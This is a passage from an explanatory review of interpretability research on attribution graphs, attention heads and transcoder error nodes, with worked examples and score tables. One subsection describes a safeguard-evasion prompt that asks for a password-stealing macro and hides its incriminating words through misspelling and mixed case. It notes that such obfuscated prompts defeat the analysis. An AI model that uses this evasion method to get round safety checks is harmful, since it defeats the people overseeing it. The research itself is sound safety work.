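The new graph only partly explains the origin of the "correct answer" feature that leads the model to choose 1945. The feature seems to have two sources: features at the same token for 1945 as the year the war ended, and "end of World War 2" features on the words of the question. But error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism any further. On this prompt, frozen attention hid how the model chose the answer, and once QK attribution had recovered that step, reconstruction error still hid how the model recognized the answer as correct. The second gap is arguably more important, because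 the missing part includes the history knowledge that the question was meant to test.

#### What the answer-selecting head does elsewhere

One of these "answer selection heads" fits its name on this prompt, but it appears to do something more general. Luger and colleagues examined it on a broad range of text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples on which it was most active. The head responds to features at the attended position that mark content as relevant in some way, and to features at the attending position that indicate the model is about to produce content with that mark. Their examples include sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. Each context activates its own set of features, but the head copies the stored content in the same way every time.

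Luger and colleagues tested whether this is one behaviour or several by looking for features that resemble "correct answer" after projection through the head's key weights. The closest ones also mark relevant content, in contexts broader than multiple choice. These features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Their best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they had looked at only a handful of examples and couldn't describe the function precisely enough to test it.

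This limits what one can infer about the head from the explanation of the World War II prompt, but it doesn't undermine the explanation itself. Kamath and colleagues had warned that their labels for heads describe a role on only one prompt.

### Turning a word into its opposite

Given the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (*The opposite of "small" is "*), the model outputs "grand" (big). The original graph has edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it doesn't explain why the first should activate the second here, when in most sentences they should not. Anthropic's researchers guessed that certain "opposite heads" invert the meaning of what they copy, but they had no way to confirm this or to find out what determines when such heads do it.

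Heads with suitable weights exist in other models. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, an online post, describes heads whose OV circuits map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south" in models of various sizes and architectures. But OV weights are the same on every prompt. A head that always inverted meanings at full strength would make predictions worse when no opposite is needed, so something has to switch it on when one is.

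Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large", and that the switch happens in those heads' attention scores. When they inhibited "opposite" features at the attending position, the model became much less likely to answer "large" in French. Its answers shifted to "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features at the attended position had a similar but smaller effect.

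After the intervention, the model still answered with words about smallness, so it had kept the topic but no longer inverted it. This is what we would expect if "contraire" affects the answer largely by directing these heads towards "petit". An edge from "small" to "large" gives the size of the inverted signal but leaves out the instruction to invert.

### Checking whether a statement is true

The next pair of prompts shows the problem most clearly, because similar edges lead to opposite answers. The model receives an instruction to answer yes or no, followed by "The color of a banana is yellow?" It replies "Yes". When "red" replaces "yellow", it replies "No".

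Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the statement, but they found no clear evidence for this. They traced "Yes" back to "correct answer" features, and then to a feature for plausible properties of things. They traced "No" back to features for false statements about equalities, and then to one for discordant statements. The plausible-property and discordant-statement features are each active on only one of the two prompts, but both get strong inputs from the word "banana", through a mix of banana features and rather generic noun features. These inputs differ somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains why one set leads to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

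Different groups of heads carried the edge in the two cases. Kamath and colleagues call the group in the yellow case concordance heads and the group in the red case discordance heads. A standard attribution graph doesn't show this difference because it records only the total over all heads.

The feature pairs explain why one group of heads or the other attends to "banana". The heads compare the colour at the attending position with the banana features at the attended position, and the two groups respond with opposite signs. They do the same when the model checks a sum. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when the 5 becomes a 6. In these prompts, the heads attend from "23" to the second number, and the relevant features at "23" are for numbers spaced 5 apart.

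| Feature at the attending token | Feature at the attended token | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red | Banana | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Interval of 5 | 5 | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Interval of 5 | 6 | Lowers it | Raises it |

The model seems to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart and check that property against the second number. As with the banana, there was no clear sign that it calculated 18 + 5 and then compared the result with 23.

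On the banana prompt, Kamath and colleagues changed only two features, adding a "red" one and subtracting a "yellow" one at the input to the attending side of both groups of heads. The concordance heads then attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate intervention strengths. Scaling the output of a single head also flipped the answer, and scaling several heads had a stronger effect.

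Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and all the checks must pass for it to be accepted, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without doing the multiplication, because the answer is far too large and is an odd number.

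Another piece of evidence doesn't depend on features at all. The eigenvalues of the matrix $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. If a unit vector $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and the two positions contain it with strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$, their interaction along $v$ adds

$$(\alpha v)^\top W_{QK}\,(\beta v) = \alpha\beta\lambda$$

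to the score. With a positive $\lambda$, shared content attracts attention, and with a negative one it repels it. For the sum, the evidence consists of attention patterns and feature pairs, while the steering experiments concern the banana. Kamath and colleagues also don't know how wide a range of properties these heads can check, or exactly what their OV circuits turn into a verdict.

#### A head that looks for the odd one out

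Luger and colleagues found a different head that also responds to mismatches. They generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities belong to one country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. It does this because its weights reverse the sign of the association between a country and its own cities. In the residual stream, a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After projection through the head's query and key weights, the average is −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it is close to zero.

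An example from this head suggests that displaying frozen attention patterns next to the graph would often not be enough to explain them. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated word, "a", for a reason an analyst could not have guessed from the words alone. An earlier head had written Zambian features at that "a" after attending from it to the name of a Zambian charity, and the odd-one-out head was responding to those features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

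These results concern only the head's attention and don't establish what it contributes to the model's output. Its behaviour was also much harder to recognize in ordinary text than in the constructed sentences.

### The acronym with a missing word

The acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", is the least certain of the published cases. In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying the right letter in the right place, which support "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym starts with N.

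Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing word, "National", acts through attention patterns. This is plausible, because to continue with "D" after "(N", the model has to skip the first word, which the N already covers, and read from the later ones. A simpler explanation is that the word's influence may be small, since the N is already on the page and the continuation "DAG" doesn't need "National". Altering "National" in the original model, with attention free to change, would help to separate the two explanations. Kamath and colleagues' published examples do not include this prompt, so the attention explanation remains a hypothesis.

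### Comparing two lengths

Attention can also compare quantities. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model gets no direct information about line length, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit in the remaining space.

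In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. It doesn't fit, and the model predicts a line break.

The first attribution graph for this task had several edges from the previous line break to features that predict a new one. Gurnee and colleagues saw from the feature pairs that the head was comparing the length of the previous line with the current count. The leading feature at the attended position was for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the leading feature at the attending position was for a current count of 35 to 50. From the edges alone, an analyst could easily have concluded that line breaks lead to more line breaks.

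They also described the comparison geometrically. The model represents a count as a point on a curve in a few dimensions of the residual stream, with nearby counts in similar directions. One curve represents the current count $i$ and another the line width $k$. In the residual stream the two curves align only weakly, with a cosine similarity that peaks at about 0.25 where $i = k$. After multiplication by the query and key weights of what they call a boundary head, the peak similarity rises to nearly 1 and occurs where $k is slightly larger than $i$. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

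One head isn't enough to measure the space left. For example, one boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses several such heads, each with a different offset between $i$ and $k$, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes values across the whole range.

The current character count affects these heads only through the query, so a graph with frozen attention patterns has no edge from the count through any of them. If the same line had stopped at 20 characters, the edge from the line break would have been weak or absent, but neither prompt's graph would show why.

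To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of the current count at the last two tokens, within a six-dimensional subspace. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line, and so was replacing the representation of the characters remaining. These experiments confirm that the model uses both quantities, but the evidence that the heads connect them comes from the weights and the feature pairs.

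They also interfered with attention by changing the text. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in code diffs they attend to the delimiter "@@". Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt, with the line length unchanged, drew some of their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings, most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, but a few lowered it sharply. The drop tended to be larger for strings that drew away more of the counting heads' attention. This is a correlation across strings, so it is weaker evidence than the direct interventions.

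Luger and colleagues later found that one of the heads that measure line width also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. When the tokens form a year, the head attends strongly only if the year is between 1000 and 1986. They discovered this limit by trying one year after another in a fixed sentence. The feature pairs on individual examples hadn't revealed it, so explaining one attention score isn't enough to predict others.

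### What these tasks have in common

In most of these tasks, the heads copy simple information, such as a name, a letter, or the content of a line break. The main computation is selecting where to read it from. Induction requires matching the current word against earlier ones. Multiple choice requires binding each option to its label and selecting among the marked options. The yes/no prompts and the line breaks require comparing two things. The French prompt is slightly different because the copying itself turns "small" into "large", but a word elsewhere in the sentence determines whether that happens.

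All these operations need information from two positions, but every edge through an attention head starts at the position the head reads from. Features at the attending position have no edge through the head, even when they are decisive. This is why the word "opposite", the colour in the banana prompt and the current character count are all left out.

The interventions are good evidence that these failures matter to the model's answers. On at least the induction, antonym and banana prompts, changing a few features where they feed into attention scores changed the answer. A graph with frozen attention patterns would have predicted no effect through those heads.

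The published examples don't show how common such prompts are. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is crucial on a wide variety of prompts, but their case studies favoured tasks on which the graphs worked, and Kamath and colleagues picked tasks on which they expected attention to matter. Nearly all the evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and from overlapping teams at one company. Lee and colleagues' binding subspaces and the antonym heads in other models suggest that the ingredients are widespread, as do the "consistency heads" that Kamath and colleagues cite from work on arithmetic in open models. None of these studies took a random sample of prompts, built the graphs and counted how many graphs left out the deciding step.

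## What is inside an error node?

On the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues traced the answer back to a "correct answer" feature, and there error nodes blocked the way. An error node holds the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. At layer $\ell$ and position $i$, it is the vector

$$e_i^\ell = y_i^\ell - \hat{y}_i^\ell ,$$

where $y$ is the true MLP output and $\hat{y}$ the transcoder's reconstruction. The weight of its edge to a target feature is $e^\top J\, W_{enc,t}$, the same calculation as for a feature's edge. But a feature always writes in the same directions, and an analyst can label it from the texts that activate it. An error vector can point anywhere, and its direction changes from one prompt to the next, so there is nothing comparable to label.

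### Exact, without inputs, and constant

Adding the error to any reconstruction gives the true output, since $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$. If the transcoders had no features, they would reconstruct zero and each error node would contain an entire MLP output, but the local replacement model would still match the original model's logits exactly. The exact match is therefore no evidence that anyone has found the mechanism. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store features and how researchers recover them, also points out that the match includes whatever computation is in the error nodes.

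An error node has no incoming edges, even though the error it represents depends on the residual stream at that point, and therefore on earlier tokens and features. An analyst who traces a feature's inputs backward has to stop at an error node. The graph also omits any influence that an earlier feature has on the output through the error, so pruning may remove that feature.

The error also stays at its recorded value when an analyst changes a feature upstream. In the original model, the MLP would respond to the change and the transcoder might respond differently, which would leave a new error. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) isolates this effect in graphs built from sparse autoencoders. The experiment combined the exact values of the downstream features after an intervention with the reconstruction error from before it. This combination mispredicted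 the intervention's effect, even though the feature values were exact. Recomputing the error after the intervention, with the same feature values, reproduced the effect to within rounding.

### A small error can be most of a feature's input

Suppose an MLP's output is (3, 1) and the features reconstruct (2.5, 0.2). The error is then (0.5, 0.8). Training minimizes the error's squared length, which here is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89, or 8.9% of the output's squared length of 10. A target feature that reads only the second coordinate receives 0.2 from the features and 0.8 from the error node, so 80% of its input is unexplained. A target that reads only the first coordinate gets 17% of its input from the error, and one that reads a direction at a right angle to the error gets none.

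Now suppose that an earlier feature causes most of the second coordinate, through a concept that the transcoder never learned. When an analyst removes that feature from the original model, the MLP's output becomes (2.6, 0.1), and the target's input falls from 1 to 0.1. The transcoder doesn't respond to the earlier feature, so its reconstruction stays at (2.5, 0.2). The local replacement model adds the same recorded error of (0.5, 0.8), so it predicts that the target's input stays at 1.

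Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero was often not enough to change the model's prediction meaningfully, and that they had to use negative multiples of the original activations. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. The error node may help explain this. In the same example, setting the features to zero lowers the target's input only from 1 to 0.8, because the error remains. To bring the input to zero, an analyst would have to multiply the features' activations by −4.

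In a real model, a small part of a vector can also affect the output much more than the rest does. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a model's internal vector for a concept into a small component, built from directions that affect the model's later words, and the remainder. The small component held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. In a task where the model had to generate a category, replacing this component with that of a second concept put the second concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5%. The small component was chosen for its connection to the output, and the experiment didn't involve transcoders. Still, a transcoder that reproduced only the remainder would have a low squared error but miss most of what mattered in this task.

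### Where the error comes from

The simplest source of error is a concept missing from the dictionary, the transcoder's set of learned features. Ameisen and colleagues say their dictionaries are not large enough to have a feature for every concept the model might know. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. In a synthetic test that Shi and colleagues describe, the experimenters knew all 3,200 true features. Sparse autoencoders large enough to learn all of them explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features' directions, almost all belonging to the most frequent features.

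One missing feature can cut a long path. If the per-layer transcoders lacked one of the seven Copenhagen features, the trace would end there, even with the other six in the graph. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this risk because a single feature can replace the chain.

The sparsity penalty causes errors even for concepts that the dictionary contains. Early sparse autoencoders used a penalty proportional to each activation. If the right activation is 3 and the penalty equals the activation $a$, minimizing $(3 - a)^2 + a$ gives $a = 2.5$. The feature is correct but too weak, and the missing 0.5 goes into the error. A penalty on the number of active features can instead keep a useful feature off. If switching on a feature would supply a missing 0.8, it would reduce the squared error by 0.64, but a penalty of 0.7 per active feature outweighs that reduction. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty levels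 off for strongly active features, which should weaken their activations less, but it still discourages features with a small contribution.

Unusual inputs are another source of error. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP only on its training texts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with zero error on those texts could have learned a different function, with large errors on other inputs.

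Some of the model's computation may also not be sparse. If an MLP's output depends on many small contributions, a transcoder limited to a hundred or so features will leave some of them out. A curved representation, such as the one for the number of characters in a line, is an intermediate case. A set of features can approximate the curve piece by piece, and more features give a finer approximation. Shi and colleagues caution that curvature alone doesn't prove that some error must remain.

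All these problems affect sparse autoencoders too, but a transcoder has the harder task because it has to predict the result of a computation. Each of its features can only add up its inputs and apply a threshold. No single feature can therefore respond to all pairs of numbers that add up to 5 and to no others. If it is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these contain the same four numbers and so give the feature the same total input. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoder gets around this with features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A computation that needs more such features at once than the sparsity penalty allows would end up partly in the error.

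### What studies of sparse autoencoders found in the error

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced error nodes in 2024, before attribution graphs took their present form, for circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted these circuits, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. One likely reason is that an error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed up to that layer, whereas an error in an MLP output affects only what that layer adds. Transcoder errors are errors in MLP outputs, but a graph contains one for every layer and position, and they accumulate.

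Also in 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations inside a model with their sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and found that this damaged the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies that instead compared the errors with changes along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. Ameisen and colleagues offer a possible explanation in another context: a random direction may fall largely in dimensions that the model hardly uses. If so, the errors lie in directions that the model does use, so one can't treat them as harmless noise, but they are no worse than other realistic changes of the same size.

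Engels and colleagues then asked what the errors consist of. They assume that an activation $x$ is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part $D(x)$, and that the autoencoder has learned approximate versions of the $m$ most common features. The error is then

$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{missing features}} \;+\; \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m} \left(w_i\, y_i - \hat{w}_i\, \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{error from approximation}} ,$$

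where $y_i$ is the direction of a feature, $w_i$ its strength, and the hats mark the autoencoder's versions.

No one knows the true features of a language model, so Engels and colleagues looked for an indirect way to separate the error due to missing features from the autoencoder's approximation error. A missing feature is still present in the activation, so a linear map may be able to extract it. The approximation error comes from the autoencoder's nonlinear steps, so a linear map should be much worse at predicting it. They fitted such maps for autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on about 97,000 held-out activations. Depending on the autoencoder, the maps explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

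They then compared autoencoders of different widths. In the middle layers, with about the same number of features active, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, and the rest stayed roughly constant. This fits the idea that larger dictionaries learn some of the missing features but do not reduce the approximation error. Larger and smaller autoencoders also tended to have their largest errors on the same tokens. If transcoders behave similarly, a larger dictionary would reduce the error on a difficult passage, but that error would probably still be among the largest.

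Two further tests support the split. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from one Gemma autoencoder. The autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were somewhat less interpretable. In a simulation with known amounts of added noise, the method's estimates of the dense part and the approximation error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. But the difference between the new autoencoders is small, and a similar simulation with random vectors in place of real features did not work as expected. Shi and colleagues add that part of the error can be predictable without consisting of interpretable features.

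Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part matters too. Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the unpredictable part with a better procedure for choosing the active features. This lowered total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left that part almost unchanged.

Engels and colleagues had more success predicting the error at one layer from the autoencoder features of the components just before it, which explained up to about 10% of the total error. This suggests that error nodes could have some incoming edges, though the evidence is only correlational. They mention circuit analysis as an immediate use of these predictions.

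The detailed results in this line of work come from autoencoders, mostly ones trained on the residual stream. The three terms apply naturally to transcoders, but their relative sizes may differ, because a transcoder can also fail to predict when a concept should appear. For transcoders, the clearest published evidence of the error's effect comes from graphs in which it prevented an explanation.

### A refusal without a visible cause

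Ameisen and colleagues describe one such graph. The prompt asks for an office macro that steals passwords, with the incriminating words misspelled and in mixed upper and lower case. The model refuses. The graph contains refusal-related features on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, so the last steps before the refusal are visible. But almost all the nodes on the misspelled words are error nodes, so researchers can't trace where the refusal features came from.

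The model may have deciphered the words and recognized a request for malware, treated the odd spelling itself as suspicious, or reacted to a word that was still legible. The graph can't distinguish between these explanations, though they lead to different predictions about other prompts. A model that reacts to the spelling would refuse harmless requests written in the same way, and one that reacts to a legible word might comply when that word is absent.

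Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by the number of error nodes, because the prompt is far from typical text and the transcoder is likely to do badly on it. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose, so graphs may be least informative on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

A large error may be a useful sign that something unusual is happening. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses statistics of attribution graphs to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning. Its classifier's inputs include the total and average influence of the error nodes. Such a classifier can use the size of the error even if nobody knows what the error contains.

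### Gaps that would remain without any error

A perfect transcoder would make every error node zero, but two other gaps would remain. One is that attribution graphs leave out features that matter because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer a question. Features for familiar names and for questions with known answers suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know, an analyst has to find what suppressed the "can't answer" features.

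Suppose such a feature has a threshold of 1. The question contributes +3 to its preactivation and a familiar-name feature contributes −2.5. The total, 0.5, is below the threshold, so the feature is off. It adds nothing to the MLP's output, so omitting it from the graph adds nothing to an error node. By default, the graph shows only active features, so it omits both this feature and the −2.5 edge that kept it off. Without the familiar name, the feature would be active at 3 and could stop the model from answering.

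An analyst who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but finding such a feature among tens of millions is hard. Ameisen and colleagues did so by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin, and looking at features active in at least one of the two. They also suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. Looking at connections across many prompts doesn't automatically solve the problem. A common way to discard irrelevant connections is to keep only those between features that are often active together, but this also discards the connection between a feature and one it always suppresses, because the two are never active together.

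The second gap is between a feature and the label people give it. Ameisen and colleagues write that their labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. They list this as a major source of error, but the error is in the analyst's description, so it does not appear in any error node. For instance, they collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Several features encouraged the model to write "during", but each was active on only some of the prompts, and the label "say 'during'" doesn't show what distinguishes them.

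A label can also be wrong about what a feature computes. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, based on the texts that activated it, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They could discover the mistake because they could test the feature on every addition problem with numbers below 100. There is no such complete list of inputs for a feature that seems to represent a harmful request.

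In other cases, a feature is inactive where its label implies that it should be active. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 that responds to words beginning with S, but not to the word "short". A separate feature for "short" encoded the first letter instead. Removing that feature at "short" lowered the score of the correct letter by more than 6 relative to the others, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. In a simplified version of this situation, Shi and colleagues show that the reconstruction can still be perfect. The error would then be zero, but an analyst who relied on the labels would conclude that the model had not used the first letter of "short".

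## How much of the computation do error nodes hide?

Some graphs depend on error nodes far more than others, so Ameisen and colleagues compute two scores for each graph. Both scores range from 0 to 1 and use an estimate of how much each node influences the output. The pruning step ranks nodes by the same estimate.

### From edges to influence

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix $A$, in which row $v$ lists the inputs to node $v$.
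2. Replace each weight with its absolute value, so that a contribution of −2 counts as much as one of +2. (Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative.)
3. Divide each row by its sum. The inputs to every node now add up to 1, and the entry $\hat{A}_{v,u}$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from node $u$. The rows for tokens and error nodes stay at zero, because these nodes have no inputs.
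4. Multiply the shares along each path through the graph and add up the results over all paths.

Step 4 doesn't require listing the paths. The matrix $\hat{A}^2$ contains all the two-step paths, $\hat{A}^3$ the three-step paths, and so on, so the total is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I .$$

The entry $B_{t,u}$ is the influence of node $u$ on output node $t$. If a graph has several output nodes, the method averages the influence over them, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. The *circuit-tracer* library, as Hanna and colleagues describe it, includes output nodes for the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability.

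Take a graph with one token, one feature and one output logit. The logit gets 0.7 of its input from the feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature gets 0.8 of its input from the token and 0.2 from a second error node. Three paths lead to the logit:

| Path | Influence | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error node → logit | 0.30 | 1 |
| Error node → feature → logit | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 2 |
| Token → feature → logit | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 2 |

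The three values sum to 1, because every path has to start at either a token or an error node.

### The two scores

The replacement score is the total influence of the tokens, which is 0.56 in this graph. The other 0.44 comes from error nodes.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node with inputs, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that does not come from error nodes, which is 0.7 for the logit and 0.8 for the feature. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The logit has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.7, so

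$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.74 .$$

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train cross-layer transcoders, states the formulas in this form and averages only over nodes that have inputs. A program that also included the tokens and error nodes, and counted them as fully explained because no error feeds into them, would give the same graph a completeness of 0.84. Completeness scores from different programs are comparable only if the programs use the same convention.

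Completeness gives partial credit to a node that is mostly explained, whereas the replacement score counts only paths that lead all the way back to a token. With the formulas above, the two have an exact relationship:

$$1 - \text{replacement} = (1 - \text{completeness}) \times L ,$$

where $L$ is the average number of steps in a path, weighted by the path's influence. In the example, $L$ is 1.7, and 0.26 × 1.7 = 0.44. Each step back is another chance to run into an error node, so a graph with long paths can have a low replacement score even if errors supply little of the input to any one node.

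### Scores for the first cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They built one graph with a CLT and one with per-layer transcoders, with 10 million features in each case.

| Graph for the "telephone" prompt | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
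| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have almost equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores. If these scores follow the formulas above, the average path has about 2.0 steps in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph. The CLT graph therefore has a higher replacement score mainly because its paths are shorter, not because its nodes are better explained. Some of this gain may come from representing the model's own connections less faithfully.

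These four numbers describe a single prompt. To get averages, Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for 260 short passages of ordinary text. They didn't use more because each graph takes a lot of compute to generate. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns. At equal training compute instead of equal size, cross-layer transcoders were better than per-layer ones on some measures and about the same on others.

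#### Reconstruction error

Researchers can also measure the errors directly, before building any graph. The normalized reconstruction error, which compares the size of the error with the size of the MLP output, was about 11.5% for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model. It was 21.7% for the largest one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though that CLT had three times as many features and more active features per token. Most of the published case studies are of Haiku, the model with the larger errors.

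#### Running the model without error nodes

A harsher test is to replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and run the model without error nodes. The 50% next-token agreement for the 18-layer model comes from this test. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicts correctly, so the replacement model got half of them wrong.

The test is harsher because errors compound from layer to layer and can change where the attention heads attend. In an attribution graph, the error nodes and frozen attention patterns prevent both. A replacement score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean the features alone could reproduce 61% of the model's predictions.

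### What pruning removes

The scores above leave out the cost of making a graph small enough to read. To include it, Ameisen and colleagues count every node that pruning removes as an error node and compute the scores again. They give the results for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
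|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 100 or so nodes, from 236 down to 137, lowers completeness by only 0.04, but later removals lower it more per node. Going from 55 nodes to 27 lowers it by 0.12. The default setting keeps 80% of the influence but leaves a completeness of only 0.70 on this prompt.

For long prompts, the graph may be incomplete even before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues describe a procedure that traces inputs only for the most influential nodes, up to a fixed number, and treats the rest as errors while it runs. The *circuit-tracer* library has a similar limit because the number of active features grows with prompt length. A low score on a long prompt may therefore partly reflect the limit on how many nodes are traced.

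The simplified diagrams in publications, with a dozen or so labelled boxes, contain still less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues don't score them, because they omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognize a prompt as a maths problem. Leaving these out is reasonable in an illustration, but a graph's score doesn't apply to the diagram drawn from it.

### Can better training remove the errors?

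Zhuo and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by changing how a CLT selects its active features. JumpReLU CLTs such as Anthropic's limit the number of active features only indirectly, through the sparsity penalty. A common alternative called TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. The simplest version for a CLT keeps the same number in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues instead pool the features of all layers and keep the highest-ranked ones for each token. They rank a feature by its activation times the length of its decoder vectors, which measures how much it would write to the model.

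They trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers, using 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.2 million in total. Their measure of error in layer $\ell$ is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU}^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^\ell - \bar{y}^\ell\|^2} ,$$

where $\bar{y}^\ell$ is the average MLP output. A transcoder that always predicted the average would have an FVU of 100%. Because the lengths are squared, an FVU of 27% still means that the error is typically about half as long as the output's deviation from its average.

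Zhuo and colleagues also tested a scheme that selects features across a whole batch of tokens during training and uses fixed thresholds afterwards. They computed the graph scores on the same 100 prompts for all four schemes:

| How the CLT selects features | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
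| TopK across a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Selecting across layers gives the best result in every column that measures quality, but the improvement is small compared with the 38% of influence on the output that still comes from error nodes. Completeness is much higher, at 0.90, because the paths are long. The relationship between the scores implies an average of nearly four steps. The weights of this CLT are public, so any researcher can now use the transcoder that was scored.

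The JumpReLU result is weak evidence about Anthropic's CLTs, because Zhuo and colleagues used a different penalty, which pushes the number of active features towards a target. Their JumpReLU version left 41% of its features unused, compared with about 3% in the TopK version that selects across layers. Comparing the two groups' error percentages is also uninformative, because their models and dictionary sizes differ so much.

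#### The middle layers

The average FVU hides large differences between layers. When every layer of the Qwen model had the same number of active features, the FVU was roughly 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. Selecting features across layers instead moved them to where they were most needed, so most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features per token and the last layer received fewer than one on average. This lowered the FVU in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and raised it slightly in the last nine layers.

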